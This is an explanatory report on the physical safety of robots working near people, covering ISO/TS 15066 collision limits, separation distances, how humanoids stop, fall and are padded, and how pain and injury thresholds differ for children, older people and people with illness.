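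The two methods can give quite different effective masses. For a Franka Emika arm, Kirschner and colleagues calculated 5.5 kilograms with the simple rule and 2.9 with the exact formula. Zanella and colleagues note that the simple rule is usually more cautious but allows too much speed in postures where the true effective mass is higher than the rule's estimate.

A robot can also make itself effectively lighter. An arm with spare joints can reach the same point in several postures, and the controller can choose one with a low effective mass in the direction of a likely collision. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi instead propose having the controller adjust the motors so that the arm responds to a push as a lighter one would. Their simulated robots moved faster within the same force limits. On a real robot, the controller would have to make this adjustment extremely quickly, because the force in the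 forearm example peaks after about 9 milliseconds, which gives a controller that updates 500 times a second four or five cycles.

### How well the formula predicts real impacts

Kirschner and colleagues tested the formula on four commercial arms by driving them into a measuring device set up to imitate a trapped hand. In the formula, they used an infinite mass for the hand, the simple rule for the robot's mass and a force limit of 280 newtons. The measured force exceeded the limit in five of eight combinations of robot and position, reaching 427 newtons in the worst case.

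The exact formula for effective mass did not solve the problem, because it allowed the Franka Emika arm to move at 0.55 m/s instead of 0.40 m/s, and the force rose to 347 newtons in one position and 413 newtons in the other. The more accurate mass removed a safety margin that had happened to offset other errors. The team advises against using the formula to estimate forces on a clamped hand.

It also reports that the formula greatly overestimates forces on the back, but this finding is doubtful. For all four robots, the listed test speeds are less than half the speed the formula gives for a clamped back at the stated limit of 420 newtons, so low forces are to be expected.

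*3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues, 2020) reports 934 measurements with two robot arms moving down onto a similar device. At the same speed, the force could more than double depending on where in its workspace the arm struck. It was highest close to the robot's base and at low heights. A single speed limit for the whole workspace is therefore too fast in some places and needlessly slow in others.

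For one of the arms, a UR10e, the formula gave 0.13 m/s for a clamped hand. The arm could move at 0.16 m/s and stay within the 140-newton limit when it was 0.8 metres out from the base and 0.4 metres above it. Because this arm always sprang back, Svarny and colleagues argue that the 280-newton limit should apply, which would allow 0.36 m/s. The other arm, a KUKA, kept pressing and oscillating after the impact, so the argument would not hold for it.

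These errors arise partly because the formula treats the robot as a passive mass, whereas a real arm's motors push, brake or reverse during the impact. Measurement avoids this problem but is slow. Kirschner and colleagues needed almost an hour to find a permissible speed for one position and one body part, and they estimate that three positions and two body parts would take more than five hours.

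### The price of not knowing who is where

Factories usually deal with uncertainty by assuming the worst case. According to *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, they typically set one constant robot speed, low enough for the most restrictive collision possible at the workplace.

Zanella and colleagues calculated what such assumptions cost for a Franka Emika arm without a tool, averaging over many positions and 20 directions of impact. Their results for a robot approaching a forearm show how quickly the permitted speed falls:

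| Body part assumed | Can it recoil? | Robot's effective mass | Speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forearm | Yes | Exact formula | 1.69 |
| Forearm | Yes | Simple rule | 1.32 |
| Forearm | No | Exact formula | 0.62 |
| Forearm | No | Simple rule | 0.34 |
| Face | Yes | Simple rule | 0.15 |
| Face | No | Simple rule | 0.10 |

The last two rows apply when the robot cannot tell which part of the body it might hit and must assume it could hit the face. It can then move at only 6 to 9 per cent of the speed that full information would permit. At 0.10 m/s, it needs ten seconds to move its hand one metre.

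The paper's percentages are more reliable than some of its speeds. Its hand speed of 2.2 m/s corresponds to a force limit of about 400 newtons, not the 280 in the standard. Its speeds for the forearm and face match the standard's limits.

According to the paper, better perception would gain the most speed. The arithmetic is correct, but safety would then depend on the sensors. If a camera mistakes a child's face for an adult's forearm, the robot reaches the child at about ten times the acceptable speed.

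### Pain limits and injury limits

Some researchers have used limits on energy instead of force, especially before ISO/TS 15066 appeared. They drew on injury research, much of it for car safety. Zanella and colleagues describe experiments that measured the energy needed to break skull bone or parts of the neck. For skull bone, this energy varied less with loading speed than the peak force did.

An energy limit is practical because it is a single number and requires less knowledge of the contact surface or the tissue. It also varies less between people, since a fracture is an objective event while a pain threshold depends on what a subject reports.

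But energy is a poor guide to pain. Zanella and colleagues point out that a needle causes sharp pain, while a foam ball delivering the same energy causes little or none. The injury data also come mainly from corpses, crash-test dummies and reconstructed accidents, which provide little information about bruises and other mild injuries. Zanella and colleagues therefore regard pain thresholds as the more cautious basis for a limit. This is clearly right for everyday contact, since people would not accept a robot that merely avoided breaking their bones. An energy limit makes more sense as an additional safeguard against severe accidents.

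Researchers also disagree about which energy to limit. In the forearm example, the tissue may store at most 1.28 joules, but the robot may carry up to 3.84 joules because the arm recoils. Some controllers cap the robot's entire kinetic energy at 1.28 joules. Zanella and colleagues call this needlessly strict in general, because it treats every body part as clamped. But that assumption is appropriate when the robot cannot rule out a wall behind the person.

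### Keeping a distance instead

Speed and separation monitoring avoids most of these difficulties by stopping the robot before it touches anyone. In ISO 10218-2 (ISO, 2025), the annex on separation distance is mandatory, while the annex on force and pressure limits is only informative.

The protective separation distance is the shortest permitted distance between a person and any hazardous moving part of the robot. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot* sets out the formula from ISO/TS 15066:

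S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

The table applies it to a robot that moves at 1 m/s, takes 0.1 seconds to react and then brakes steadily for 0.2 seconds. The walking speed of 1.6 m/s is the standard's default when the system does not measure the person's speed. The values for reach and the person's position come from DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026), an information sheet on cameras and laser scanners that monitor a volume of space.

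| Term | Meaning | Calculation | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| S_h | How far the person walks before the robot stands still | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.2) | 0.48 |
| S_r | How far the robot moves before it reacts | 1 × 0.1 | 0.10 |
| S_s | How far the robot moves while braking | ½ × 1 × 0.2 | 0.10 |
| C | How far a body part can reach in before the sensor detects it | 0.85 + 0.07 | 0.92 |
| Z_d | Uncertainty about the person's position | | 0.05 |
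| Z_r | Uncertainty about the robot's position | | about 0 |
| **S** | | | **1.65** |

More than half of the distance allows for an outstretched arm that the sensor has not yet detected. Even a robot that moved very slowly and stopped the moment it reacted would need about 1.1 metres. Better sensors therefore shorten the distance more than better brakes do. In DGUV's example, a system that can detect objects 55 millimetres wide instead of 70 shortens the distance from 1.45 to 0.97 metres, because it detects the arm sooner.

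Much smaller figures are sometimes misleading. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) calculates 0.236 metres for a UR10e arm, but leaves out the reach and the uncertainty about the person's position. The example also has the arm stop from 5 m/s within 100 milliseconds and 50 millimetres, but steady braking over that time would take 250 millimetres.

In a factory, a distance of 1.65 metres is often acceptable. *Vision and RTLS Safety Implementation in an Experimental Human—Robot Collaboration Scenario* recommends the method for places where people only pass by. The robot slows down or stops until the person leaves, and the company loses a few seconds of production.

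At home, people stay near the robot rather than just passing by. Many kitchens and hallways are so narrow that anyone in them would be within 1.65 metres of it. A robot at the sink would stop when someone came in to cook and remain still until they had finished. It could not hand anyone a cup or help them out of a chair, because both tasks require it to move while closer than 1.65 metres to a person.

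The method also relies on assumptions about people that do not hold in a home. DGUV notes that the underlying standard covers only people aged 14 or over. Sensors usually leave a gap above the floor, because they would otherwise register the floor as an obstacle. In a DGUV study, 41 of 43 schoolchildren aged at least 14 crawled through a gap 300 millimetres high. In a home, a baby on the floor might not enter the monitored space.

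A robot could combine the two modes, moving quickly while people are far away and slowing to a contact-safe speed when they come near. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) treats them as two caps on the robot's speed. In a home, however, the lower cap would apply most of the time. Someone who bends down to a dishwasher, or a child standing beside it, has their face at the height of the robot's hands. The formula then allows only 0.10 to 0.16 m/s for arms as light as those in these examples, which are fixed to a base rather than attached to a walking body.

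## What changes when the robot walks and can fall

A robot arm on a fixed base stays where it is when its motors stop, but a two-legged robot stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance. It can stand still while its centre of mass is above the small area enclosed by its feet. Walking repeatedly moves the centre of mass outside that area, and the robot must place its next foot correctly to catch itself.

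### Why cutting the power is dangerous

The classic emergency response in a factory is a category 0 stop, which cuts power immediately. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) points out that this makes a walking robot fall, possibly onto the person the stop was meant to protect. The robot's safe state is a balanced stance, which requires working motors, sensors and software.

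Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* explains that an earlier version of the company's warehouse humanoid, Digit, fell when it lost contact with its external safety controller. Agility later added a category 1 stop, which keeps the power on until the robot has come to a controlled halt and then cuts it. This prevents a fall only if the robot halts in a posture it can hold without power.

A walking robot also takes longer to stop. If the command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot usually has to finish the step first, and braking too hard can itself cause a fall. Ding and colleagues at Siemens measured this on a Unitree G1 that carried small cubes between two workstations. The robot took 0.3 to 1.0 seconds to stop after receiving the command, and sensing and communication normally added about a tenth of a second. When the team cut the wireless connection in 12 trials, the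 robot stopped without falling each time, but took 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. The paper's worst-case estimate of about 1.1 seconds is therefore too low. It leaves out most of the 192 milliseconds the system may wait before treating the connection as lost.

These times affect how much distance the robot must keep. A humanoid that walks at 1 m/s, reacts in 0.27 seconds and takes one second to stop would need a separation of about 3.8 metres, compared with 1.65 metres for the robot in the earlier example.

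Reliability is also a problem. In the Siemens reference system that Ding and colleagues use for comparison, the switches that cut the power have a dangerous failure rate of about 1.5 per billion hours. Nobody has established a comparable rate for the G1's balancing software, which runs on an ordinary computer. Engineers can certify the light curtain and the safety controller by established methods, but not the balancing software that brings the robot to a halt. The standard for industrial robots that balance is still a draft.

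Some researchers train a neural network to estimate whether a stop would succeed from the robot's current state. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, use such an estimate to trigger the stop before the robot reaches a state from which it cannot stop safely. Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, also trained the stopping movement itself. In simulation, it succeeded in 96.4 per cent of 179,650 stops from poses and speeds taken from recordings of human motion. At speeds below 2 m/s, more than 94 per cent of stops succeeded, and the limit of recovery was around 2 to 3 m/s.

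A harder test triggered the stop near the riskiest moment of 59 movement sequences, such as dancing, fighting and running. Fourteen sequences failed at least once in ten attempts, and five failed at least seven times.

When the estimate is unfavourable, the robot lets its joints give way with some resistance instead of trying to stay upright. Long and colleagues report that 99.78 per cent of the stops their system approved succeeded, and that it wrongly approved 3.89 per cent of the stops that were bound to fail. If both figures refer to the same simulated stops, the system also rejected about a third of the stops that would have worked. This caution makes sense when the robot is alone, but it also means the robot will sometimes fall beside a person when it could have stayed upright.

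### Walking into someone

When a humanoid walks into a person, its trunk is moving as well as its arms, so much more mass takes part in the impact. Full-scale humanoids weigh 30 to 80 kilograms, according to Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeFall*. For a 65-kilogram robot carrying 2.5 kilograms, the simple rule in ISO/TS 15066 (half the moving mass plus the payload) gives an effective mass of 35 kilograms. The table compares the permitted speeds with those for the 4-kilogram robot in the earlier examples:

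| Body region | Free to recoil, 4 kg (m/s) | Free to recoil, 35 kg (m/s) | Clamped, 4 kg (m/s) | Clamped, 35 kg (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Chest | 0.93 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.15 |
| Lower arms and wrists | 1.39 | 1.16 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| Thighs and knees | 1.01 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.17 |

The limit for a free forearm changes little with the heavier robot because the reduced mass cannot exceed the lighter of the two masses. The forearm has an effective mass of 2 kilograms, so the reduced mass rises only from 1.33 to 1.89 kilograms. For the thigh, which counts as 75 kilograms, it rises from 3.8 to 23.9 kilograms, and the permitted speed falls by a factor of 2.5. When the forearm is clamped, its low mass no longer helps, and every limit in the last column is about a third of the lighter robot's.

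A speed of 0.40 m/s is a quarter of the default walking speed of 1.6 m/s. The limit applies to the closing speed, so someone walking towards the robot at 1.6 m/s exceeds it even if the robot is standing still.

The 35-kilogram figure is only a rough estimate. The effective mass may be just a few kilograms if the robot stands still and swings a loose arm sideways. If it walks with a stiff arm held out in front, much of the body's mass contributes to the impact, as in the lengthwise blow from the hinged rod.

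### The energy of a fall

A 65-kilogram robot weighs about 640 newtons, nearly three times the highest force limit for sustained contact (220 newtons, for thighs and knees). The robot could therefore exceed the limits just by lying on someone.

The energy of the fall is a separate problem. If the robot's centre of mass is 0.9 metres above the floor, its potential energy is:

65 × 9.81 × 0.9 ≈ 570 joules

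According to the spring model, the chest stores far less energy at its transient limit of 280 newtons:

280² ÷ (2 × 25,000) ≈ 1.6 joules

The ratio of about 360 to 1 greatly overstates the energy a person's chest would have to absorb. The robot's centre of mass does not drop all the way to the floor, its limbs may hit the ground first, and its own joints and shell absorb some of the energy. A standing person may stagger backwards, which reduces the force of the impact. Slight injury also begins at 1.6 joules, and the chest can absorb more than that before a rib breaks. But the comparison leaves out the person's own fall, in which their head may hit the floor, and the time they spend trapped under the robot.

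Even the start of a fall releases more than 1.6 joules, though. A robot that tips over like a rigid pole has released about 9 joules by the time it leans 10 degrees, and about 77 joules at 30 degrees. If the robot is 1.8 metres tall, its midpoint reaches the floor at about 3.6 m/s, roughly nine times the permitted speed for a knock to the chest. Walking more slowly would hardly change this, because nearly all the energy comes from the robot's weight and height.

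### Contact anywhere on either body

The factory check covers a few known points of contact, but a humanoid can bump into people with its elbow, hip, knee or back, and people also reach for the robot. In *Requirement-Driven Design of Whole-Body Social Tactile Sensing via Virtual Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), participants in one scenario touched a virtual humanoid on the head, shoulders, hands and back. Measuring every pairing of robot part and human body region is hardly feasible. Ten robot parts and 12 body regions make 120 pairs, which would take almost three working weeks to measure at the pace of Kirschner and colleagues, and that is for a single position of the robot.

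Several contacts can also happen at once. If two hands each push on someone's chest with 100 newtons, each is within the 140-newton limit, but the person bears 200 newtons. The table sets no limit on the total force.

The robot's joints can pinch fingers. The force in a closing joint equals its torque divided by the distance from the axis, so a knee with a torque of 100 newton metres can squeeze a finger 5 centimetres from its axis with 2,000 newtons. The limit for hands and fingers is 140 newtons. To stay within that limit, the knee could exert no more than 7 newton metres, too little to hold up a full-size robot with bent legs. Designers therefore have to keep fingers out with covers or leave gaps wide enough that the joint cannot trap them.

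Carried objects change both the mass and the contact area. The latest Digit can carry about 50 pounds (23 kilograms), according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). Under the simple rule, this load would raise the effective mass of a 65-kilogram robot to about 55 kilograms, but the permitted speed for a knock to the thigh would fall only from 0.40 to 0.35 m/s. The shape of the load matters more, because if the corner of a crate touches 0.3 square centimetres of thigh muscle, the pressure limit allows only 150 newtons and the permitted speed drops to 0.12 m/s. A robot that handles many different objects would need shape information for each one.

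Finally, every push on a person also pushes the robot back. Suppose the robot's centre of mass is 10 centimetres in front of its heels and its hands push at a height of 1.2 metres. A steady push of about 53 newtons would then tip it over backwards, well below the 140-newton limit for the chest. The robot can push harder if it leans forward, but then it may fall towards the person if they step aside. This is a serious difficulty for functional touch, because the person may suddenly pull, lean or let go.

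### Kneeling when people approach

Agility Robotics' answer is to make the robot stop or sit before anyone gets close. The company unveiled Digit 5 in September 2026. According to Claims Journal, the robot uses sensors to detect people nearby and gives visual and audible signals before it moves. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees as a person comes round a corner. Agility's chief technology officer, Pras Velagapudi, said the response depends on the kind of human presence the robot detects.

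If kneeling lowers the centre of mass of a 65-kilogram robot from 0.9 to 0.5 metres, it reduces the robot's potential energy from about 570 to 320 joules. The greater benefit is that the knees and feet together can form a base wide enough for the robot to stay up without power.

But the robot must finish kneeling before the person arrives. If kneeling takes two seconds, someone walking at 1.6 m/s covers 3.2 metres in that time. A kneeling robot also has to stop its task, and it cannot steady or lift anyone. Agility calls its goal cooperative safety, which means sharing a space with people at a safe distance. That is closer to speed and separation monitoring than to a rule for acceptable contact.

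Koetsier (2026) reports in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* that Digit 5 is due to ship in 2027, with a pendant that lets a human manager stop the robot as an additional safeguard. Before the unveiling, Agility Robotics wrote that every Digit it had deployed worked behind physical barriers.

### Controlled falls, padding and lighter arms

A robot that cannot avoid falling can still fall more gently. In *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025), a G1 whose motors went limp had higher accelerations and joint forces than one with a trained falling movement, with force peaks above 400 newtons. *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also found that a limp fall was the most damaging. But a controller not trained for falls produced higher contact forces than holding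 a default pose, so leaving the motors on is not enough.

SafeFall uses one network to predict unavoidable falls and a second to take over and direct the landing. Meng and colleagues report that it cut peak contact forces by 68.3 per cent compared with unprotected falls. All this work is meant to protect the robot. In SafeFall's training, an impact on the head or hands counts 2,000 times as much as one on the torso, thighs or elbows, so the robot learns to land on its heavy, sturdy parts. Landing that way is the wrong choice if someone is lying underneath. To protect people as well, the training score would have to include their positions, and the robot would need to see them while falling.

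Padding protects both the robot and the person it hits. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety*, covered a 42-kilogram humanoid with a material that is soft in normal use and stiffens on impact. When they dropped a 5-kilogram weight from 1 metre, a 12-millimetre layer reduced the peak force from 86.8 to 11.2 kilonewtons. The padded robot survived more than 30 falls, while the unpadded one broke after one or two.

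The results for the surroundings are less impressive. When the team pushed the robot over, padding reduced the peak pressure on the floor from 122.8 to 71.6 megapascals. When the robot's arm struck a punching bag, padding reduced the peak pressure from 19.4 to 8.0 megapascals. One megapascal is 100 newtons per square centimetre, so the padded arm still reached 800 N/cm², which exceeds the highest limit for a brief knock anywhere on the body, 600 N/cm². The pressure on a person might differ from that on a punching bag, and a slower blow would produce less pressure, but the test is no evidence that padding alone makes such a blow acceptable.

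Drives with lower gear ratios reduce the effective mass behind a blow from the arm. Many robots use small, fast motors with high gear ratios, and the motor's resistance to acceleration, as felt at the joint, grows with the square of that ratio. Lowering the ratio from 100 to 10 lowers the multiplier from 10,000 to 100. If a better drive cut an arm's effective mass from 4 to 2 kilograms, the permitted speed for a knock to the chest would rise from 0.93 to about 1.28 m/s. In a fall, however, the robot's total weight matters, and changing the gear ratio does not reduce it.

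### Skin and reflexes

A robot can react to contact on its back or hip only if it has sensors that detect it. Whole-body tactile skin detects such contact with many small pressure sensors spread over the robot's surface. *Humanoid Locomotion and Manipulation* (2025), a survey, describes humanoids that use this skin to control contact forces all over the body, even while dancing with a person. The Italian company Generative Bionics is building a humanoid, Gene.01, whose skin also senses proximity and temperature. The company plans its first shipyard tests for early 2027 and a commercial launch between 2028 and 2030, according to Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026).

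Proximity sensors give the robot more time to react because they respond before contact. In *Egocentric Tactile and Proximity Sensors as Observation Priors for Humanoid Collision Avoidance*, Kohlbrenner, Pudasaini and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid's controller to dodge balls. The controller could learn this from raw distance readings, without calculating the ball's position, as long as the sensors had enough range.

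Once contact has begun, a fixed arm can spring back. A humanoid that jerks its arm or trunk away may lose its balance, and its learned controller may correct the withdrawal as an error. *ReflexArc* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems on a G1 with sensor patches on its wrists, elbows, knees, chest, back and feet. A separate reflex sends a withdrawal command to the motors within 10 milliseconds, bypassing the main controller, which updates only every 20 milliseconds. The team also trained the main controller to keep its balance during the reflex without cancelling it. When they left out the training against cancelling, the average withdrawal shrank from 11.1 to 6.7 centimetres.

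In a test of the timing, the robot swung its arm down onto a box, once with the fast reflex and once with the same reflex delayed by 20 milliseconds. The first force peak was 14.25 newtons with the fast reflex and 21.64 with the delay. Both are far below the limits in ISO/TS 15066, so the experiment shows that a faster reflex reduces the force, but not that it would protect someone in a hard collision. In the spring model, the force from a 35-kilogram robot peaks after about 11 milliseconds on a forearm and 34 on a thigh. A reflex that takes 10 milliseconds would come too late to reduce the peak on the forearm much. It would have some time to act on the thigh, but the motors would have to slow a much heavier mass.

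The patches cover only the places that collide most often, which Wang, Li and colleagues name as the main limitation. Software might fill some of the gaps. *UniTac* (2025) describes a method that locates touches on a robot dog and a fixed arm without touch-sensitive skin. This would probably be harder on a walking humanoid, because the software would have to distinguish a light touch from the jolt of each footstep.

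## People on whom the limits were not measured

All the limits and speeds so far are based on measurements of healthy adults. The Mainz and Fraunhofer teams tested people of working age. The South Korean study *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2019) tested a narrower group of 90 men aged 20 to 50 and excluded anyone with a pacemaker, an artificial joint or a chronic illness. Even among these men, pain thresholds at the abdomen ranged from 19 to 250 N/cm².

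Such exclusions make sense in an experiment that hurts people, but a robot in a shopping centre may touch anyone. The draft ISO/DTR 21260 does not solve this problem. ISO lists consumers among the people it may affect, but the draft's limits apply only to adults and only to the body up to the shoulders.

### Children

Paez-Granados and Billard (2022), in *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children*, used a child dummy 1.05 metres tall and weighing 15 kilograms, about the size of a child aged three to five. They struck its head at a height of 84 centimetres, roughly hip height for an adult and within easy reach of a full-size humanoid's hanging hand. A swing of that hand that would bump an adult's thigh could hit a child that size in the face. For a robot with an effective mass of 4 kilograms, the formula in ISO/TS 15066 permits 1.01 m/s against a free thigh but only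 0.16 m/s against a face.

A child's low weight raises the speed the formula permits, because a lighter body part recoils more easily. If a walking robot with an effective mass of 35 kilograms bumps an adult's chest, the limit is 0.41 m/s. Reducing the chest's effective mass from 40 to 8 kilograms for a child, and changing nothing else, raises the limit to 0.69 m/s.

The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that a child's chest can take the same 280 newtons as an adult's. If the child's limit were below about 165 newtons, the robot would have to move more slowly than it does for an adult. ISO/TS 15066 gives no force limit for children. The same force also accelerates a lighter head more. The dummy's head weighs 2.7 kilograms, compared with 4.4 in the standard, so it would accelerate about 1.6 times as much.

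In the crash tests, a mobility robot on a rail system ran into the dummies. In most tests it carried a dummy passenger, for a total of 133 kilograms. It also hit the child dummy's chest four times without the passenger, at 60 kilograms. At 3.1 m/s with the passenger, the probability of serious injury (grade 3 or higher on the Abbreviated Injury Scale) from a blow to the child's head was 14 per cent. For a blow to the chest at that speed, it was 51 per cent with the passenger and 32 per cent without. At 1.0 and 1.5 m/s, the researchers found no significant risk of serious injury to the child's head or chest from the blow itself.

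Earlier tests suggest the same. *Safety Concerns Emerging from Robots Navigating in Crowded Pedestrian Areas* (Salvini, Paez-Granados and Billard, 2021) describes collisions between robots of 80 to 200 kilograms and dummies of six- and ten-year-olds, with a low probability of injury at up to 1.66 m/s. But these results concern injuries such as fractures and do not show that a child would find a blow at 1 m/s acceptable or painless.

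Paez-Granados and Billard also simulated head impacts and concluded that a robot could give a small child a concussion at only 0.15 m/s. This is hard to believe, since toddlers bump into furniture faster than that every day. The researchers fitted the model to three head impacts at 1.0 m/s and above, so the result extrapolates far below the tested speeds. In the simulations, replacing hard plastic with rubber cut the head's peak acceleration by up to 82 per cent, which is more plausible.

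Pain data for children come mostly from medical research. Cornelissen, Donado and colleagues measured children's pain thresholds by pressing a disc of 1.1 square centimetres against the base of the thumb (*Pain hypersensitivity in juvenile idiopathic arthritis*, 2014). The median threshold was 45.8 newtons in 151 healthy children and 10.3 newtons in 58 children with chronic arthritis. The clamping limit for hands in ISO/TS 15066 is 140 newtons, about three times the median for healthy children and nearly 14 times the median for those with arthritis. Even the draft's 22-newton limit for frequent sustained contact would hurt more than half of the children with arthritis.

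Part of the gap between the two groups may come from differences in testing, because the children with arthritis were tested in Boston and the healthy children in Germany. The finding is still a problem for robots, because neither a camera nor a stranger could have identified the children with arthritis as unusually sensitive. They reported little pain in daily life, and the tested spot was not an inflamed joint.

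Younger children are also more sensitive than older ones. *Developmental and sex differences in somatosensory perception* (Blankenburg, Meyer and colleagues, 2011) reports that 86 seven-year-olds were more sensitive to most kinds of pain than 87 fourteen-year-olds. A conference abstract apparently from the same project, *Developmental and sex differences of somatosensory perception*, shows the clearest difference for pressure. None of these studies included toddlers, probably because the method requires a child to understand the instructions and signal when pressure becomes pain.

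### Age, illness and lost sensation

The evidence is mixed on whether older people feel pain sooner than younger people. *Age-Related Changes in Pain Perception Are Associated With Altered Functional Connectivity* found that older participants had higher pressure pain thresholds than younger ones at the finger, wrist and shoulder. In *Pressure and cold pain threshold reference values*, people aged 50 to 70 were less sensitive than young adults at the neck, but not at the leg or wrist. *Sex and age differences in mechanical, thermal and wetness perception*, a study of 51 people, found that older adults' thresholds were about 20 per cent lower at the heel and 18 per cent higher at the base of the spine. A fixed reduction in the limits for everyone over 65 would therefore be too strict for some parts of the body and too lax for others.

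Sex and chronic pain make a clearer difference. In *Pain thresholds in elderly individuals*, which covers 230 people aged 60 to 96, the average threshold was about 44 newtons for women and 63 for men, and about 45 for people with chronic pain and 55 for those without. *Exploring Pain and Body Composition in Children with Cancer* (Pleysier, Ickmans and colleagues, 2025) also found lower thresholds at the shin in 30 children with cancer than in 30 healthy children, and children with less muscle were more sensitive.

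Some conditions raise the pain threshold, which can be more dangerous. *Pressure pain threshold and somatosensory abnormalities in different ages and functional conditions* reports that 43 stroke survivors over 60 generally had higher pressure pain thresholds on the affected side of the body. *Effect of Social Support in Pain Sensitivity in Children with Cerebral Palsy* (Riquelme, Escobio-Prieto and colleagues, 2021) reports higher thresholds in 42 children with cerebral palsy than in 190 healthy children, although earlier studies had found the opposite.

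Reduced sensation can raise a person's pain threshold without making the tissue tougher. Someone who cannot feel a clamp will not pull away or call for help, so the pressure may last long enough to damage the skin. A limit based on that person's pain threshold would be higher than other people's, when it should be lower. The limit has to be based instead on what the tissue can bear and include a maximum duration.

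Bones also weaken with age, whether or not sensitivity to pain changes. Paez-Granados and Billard estimate that a collision at 1.0 m/s has a 7.7 per cent probability of fracturing the shin of their adult dummy, which represents an average man. They estimate that the risk is 1.68 times as high for men over 70 and 1.89 times as high for women over 70.

### Skin, implants, pregnancy and wheelchairs

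Skin tears usually come from a sideways pull. Old people's skin is thin and its layers hold together less firmly, so a hand sliding along a forearm can separate them without pressing hard. The table in ISO/TS 15066 has no limit on sideways force, and the draft's limit of 5 N/cm² for a single pass applies to adults in general.

Sideways stress equals pressure multiplied by the coefficient of friction. If that coefficient is 0.5, a fingertip that presses with 10 N/cm² while sliding produces a sideways stress of 5 N/cm², which reaches the draft's limit, although the draft permits a sustained pressure of 28 N/cm² straight into the skin. Rubber makes a blow to a child's head less severe, but it also tends to increase sideways stress because it grips skin more firmly than smooth plastic does. A slippery fabric over the rubber might help with both problems.

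A hard implant under thin skin, such as a pacemaker, can cause a pressure peak at its edge even when the robot arm pressing on it is broad and soft. Measurements on people without implants cannot show how high that peak would be.

The abdominal pain threshold protects a pregnant woman from pain, but it doesn't measure harm to the placenta or the foetus. Paez-Granados and Billard warn that many robots are tall enough to hit a pregnant woman's belly, but the researchers had no suitable dummy for testing such blows. Until there is better evidence, preventing these blows is safer than setting a limit for them.

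The main difference for a person in a wheelchair or a bed is often that the body cannot recoil, so a knock to the chest clamps the person between the robot and the backrest or mattress. This lowers the 35-kilogram robot's permitted speed from 0.41 to 0.15 m/s, even if the person's chest is as strong as anyone else's.

### Pushes that hurt nobody but cause a fall

A push can be painless and still make someone lose their balance. In *Force-Controlled Balance Perturbations Associated with Falls in Older People*, Sturnieks, Menant and colleagues (2013) put a belt around the hips of 242 people with an average age of 80. A motor pulled on the belt without warning for about half a second while the participants tried not to move their feet. On average, they had to take a step at a pull of 46 newtons backwards, 50 forwards and 70 sideways.

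ISO/TS 15066 permits 180 newtons of sustained force on the pelvis, about four times the average backward force at which participants had to step. If these thresholds followed a bell curve, about 4 per cent of participants would have had to step at 22 newtons, the draft's limit for frequent sustained contact, and about 42 per cent at 43 newtons, its once-a-day limit.

Most people who have to take a step recover without falling. But these participants could all walk 400 metres without help, so people who rely on a walking frame would probably have less margin. Participants with a below-average backward threshold were 68 per cent more likely to fall at home during the following year.

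How long a push lasts matters as much as its peak force, so a rule against toppling people has to limit both. Allowing for the time the motor took to build up and release the force, an average backward pull at the threshold delivered about 18 newton-seconds of momentum. A 4-kilogram arm moving at 0.93 m/s, the limit for a knock to the chest, carries 3.7 newton-seconds. A 35-kilogram robot at its limit of 0.41 m/s carries about 14, and it can keep pushing if it does not stop walking.

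A robot can also endanger people by letting go of them. In *Postural Responses to a Suddenly Released Pulling Force in Older Adults*, participants pulled on a string with a force of 2 or 4 kilograms (about 20 or 39 newtons) until the researchers released it without warning. They chose the larger force because it was half the average maximum that ten healthy older adults could pull without losing their balance. A robot whose arm springs back at every unexpected force could remove support just as suddenly from someone holding on to it. The robot needs to distinguish a collision from a person leaning on its arm, and reduce its support gradually when someone is leaning.

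A fall can injure a person more than the push that caused it. In 7 of the 14 crash tests with the child dummy, and in 1 of the 3 tests in which the adult dummy fell, hitting the concrete floor carried a probability of serious head injury above 50 per cent. Some of these falls followed collisions at low speed. Dummies cannot put out a hand or take a step, so these are worst cases, but a frail or surprised person may not manage to do either.

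### What lift doors and automatic doors are allowed to do

Lift doors have touched untrained people of all ages for decades. The 2014 edition of the European lift standard, EN 81-20, lets a power-operated door close with a force of up to 150 newtons after the first third of its travel. The door's kinetic energy may reach 10 joules, but only 4 joules if the device that detects people in the doorway is not working. The 2013 edition of ANSI/BHMA A156.19, a US standard for slow automatic doors, is stricter, with limits of 67 newtons and about 1.7 joules.

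The lift door's 150 newtons exceed the robot table's clamping limits for the head, chest, abdomen, hands and lower legs. The slow door's 67 newtons are almost the same as the limit for the face. The energy limits are harder to compare, because a person who can recoil absorbs only part of the door's energy. If a 100-kilogram door with 10 joules of kinetic energy hits an adult's chest, the tissue absorbs about 2.9 joules according to the spring model, compared with 1.6 joules at the robot limit.

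These limits apply to everyone, and the public accepts them, but this is weak support for applying the same limits to humanoids. A door moves along one visible line, usually has a sensor that reopens it, and cannot follow anyone or fall on them. Doors also injure people. *Complex Soft Tissue Injuries Following Elevator Door Entrapment* cites an estimate of 29,030 lift-related injuries among US children between 1990 and 2004, most often to the arms and hands.

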